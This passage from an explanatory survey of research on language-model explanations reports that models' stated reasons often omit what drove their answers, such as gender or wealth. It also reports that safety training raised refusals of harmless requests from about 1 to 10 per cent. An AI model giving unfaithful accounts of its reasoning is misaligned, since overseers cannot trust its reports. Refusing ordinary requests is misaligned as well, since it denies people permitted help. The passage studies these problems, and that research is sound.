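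| Training | Normalised gain from the rules | Refused when the rules implied it | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 81% | 92% | below 15% |
| Behaviour | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |

Explanation training produced rules that let an outsider predict the model's behaviour well. It would help an auditor who wants to know what an existing model does. Behaviour training made the model much safer, but its rules were still vague and misled Gemini more than before. The model also refused 10 per cent of ordinary, harmless requests, up from about 1 per cent. Behaviour training suits a developer who wants the model to keep to a settled policy. Like the consensus training of Schwarzschild and colleagues, it changes the model instead of explaining its earlier answers.

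Rewarding agreement can lead to empty explanations. In early attempts, the models often gave the principle "be safe" for every situation, which is too vague to predict a response because it fits nearly all of them. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific conditions, using the varied panel of judges, and penalizing needless refusals. Even so, the method failed to sharpen the rules of Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly everything in the training data, so the data couldn't test its rules about refusals. Pres and colleagues also expect the method to miss rare behaviour, which limits its use for finding ways around a model's safeguards.

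### Giving one model's reasoning to another

An explanation may also lead other models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They replaced one model's reasoning with another's and recorded whether the models then gave the same answer. A separate model first removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, so that the others couldn't copy it.

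On 100 medical calculations, agreement between models rose from a baseline of 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent. On tasks where a model must infer an instruction from examples, it rose from 54 to 62 per cent. The best results often came from a combined text, for which two models each proposed the next sentence and a third kept the one it could best predict.

Some of this agreement was on wrong answers, because the models followed bad reasoning as well as good. GPT-OSS-20B got 43 per cent of the medical calculations right with its own reasoning, but only 24 per cent with reasoning from a much smaller model. OpenThinker-7B improved from 24 to 44 per cent when it received GPT-OSS's reasoning.

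Further training showed even more clearly that models can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical task by rewarding correct answers, then gave its reasoning to the five other models. Those models agreed with one another 39 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30 per cent.

Transfer measures whether different models reach the same conclusion when given the same explanation. It doesn't show that the explanation describes how the first model reached its answer, because a clear argument written afterwards could transfer just as well. Transfer also differs from cross-model agreement, since the models all receive the same explanation and may agree only because they rely on it.

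Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also rated reasoning texts from four sources for clarity, ease of following and how confident they were that they had understood them. Sources whose reasoning produced more agreement between models tended to get better ratings. However, one unusual source among the four could create this trend, and each participant saw only five examples. Participants rated the texts from GPT-OSS significantly less clear than those from another model, but the significance tests compared individual ratings and can't show why readers preferred one text.

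Many participants also lacked the expertise to do the calculations, so the study didn't include a task that required them to use the reasoning. Its results can show that these readers found some texts easier to follow, but not that the texts were faithful or helped readers reach correct answers.

### Comparing stated reasons with many decisions

In the nursing experiment, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old candidate, a man, 26 per cent of the time. When Matton and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender. A single explanation that cites skills or experience looks reasonable, so readers can detect the omission only by comparing many answers.

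Matton and colleagues built a general method from this comparison. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age, gender and skills, and writes versions that change or remove one concept at a time. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version. They measure a concept's influence by the change in the distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_y P_{\text{changed}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{changed}}(y)}{P_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

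A concept's measured influence is 0 if the distribution of answers stays the same. For the nursing question, the two candidates' shares went from 26 and 74 per cent to 70 and 30, which gives a measured influence of 0.42. A concept's stated influence is the share of explanations that imply it mattered, and for gender this was zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between measured and stated influence across concepts.

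Fifty responses give a rough estimate for one question, so the method pools information across 30 questions in a dataset. It assumes that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size, but allows for gender favouring different candidates in different questions.

Matton and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 and two models from 2024, with questions designed to reveal social bias and questions from medical licensing exams.

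| Model | Social bias | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The estimates are too uncertain to rank the models, and the individual mismatches are more informative. For the social-bias questions, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations cited what the men were doing and the ambiguity of the question. Changing their tasks hardly affected its answers (0.03), but changing or removing their wealth did (0.64), and no explanation mentioned wealth. When the question left out their wealth, GPT-4o often named the man who had asked for help. The question was still just as ambiguous,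 so ambiguity can't have been the only reason it had declined to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training that discourages judgements about social groups, which is plausible, though they didn't examine the training.

In a medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs, which had an influence of 0.07. They never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest influence, at 0.32.

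The scores don't show whether a concept helped or hurt. Like the average absolute SHAP value, the divergence measures only how far the answers moved, and the other number measures only whether an explanation cites a concept. A model that said experience had counted against a candidate would score well even if experience had helped. The edited questions can also be unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients, and they criticise it for changing only one concept at a time.

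### Asking a model for its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, keep the direction by asking for numbers. They taught GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight *w_i* between −100 and 100 for each attribute and had the character choose the option with the larger total:

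$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

Here *o_i* is the option's value on attribute *i*, on a common scale. The models were given 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing his preferences.

The models then made 50 new choices for each character. Plunkett and colleagues used these choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated at about 0.85 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones.

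| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After it learned the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models learned from correct reports for half of the characters, and the researchers tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.75 raises this to 56 per cent. The reports therefore contained information about the choices, but the models would have misstated many individual weights.

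The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned and had to imagine. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain part of this, because the weights were no longer random. A model might choose the cheaper cereal for a poor character and also report that price matters to him because both fit the stereotype.

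Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models find their weights by introspection. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes, just as reading about someone's purchases can help a person both predict what the buyer will choose and form an opinion of the buyer's tastes. An accurate report is useful to an auditor either way, but the mechanism affects how far we should expect the accuracy to extend beyond the experiment, which tested only choices between options with a few listed attributes.

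Estimating one weight per attribute also assumes that the attributes' effects add up. In the original loan model they don't, which is why the regression in the φ-table gave the loan a coefficient of zero. A language model that scored applicants the same way couldn't correctly report the loan's effect as one number.

Plunkett and colleagues averaged each model's reports over ten prompts to get a more stable estimate. Most users ask only once, so the report they get still has any variation that averaging would have removed.
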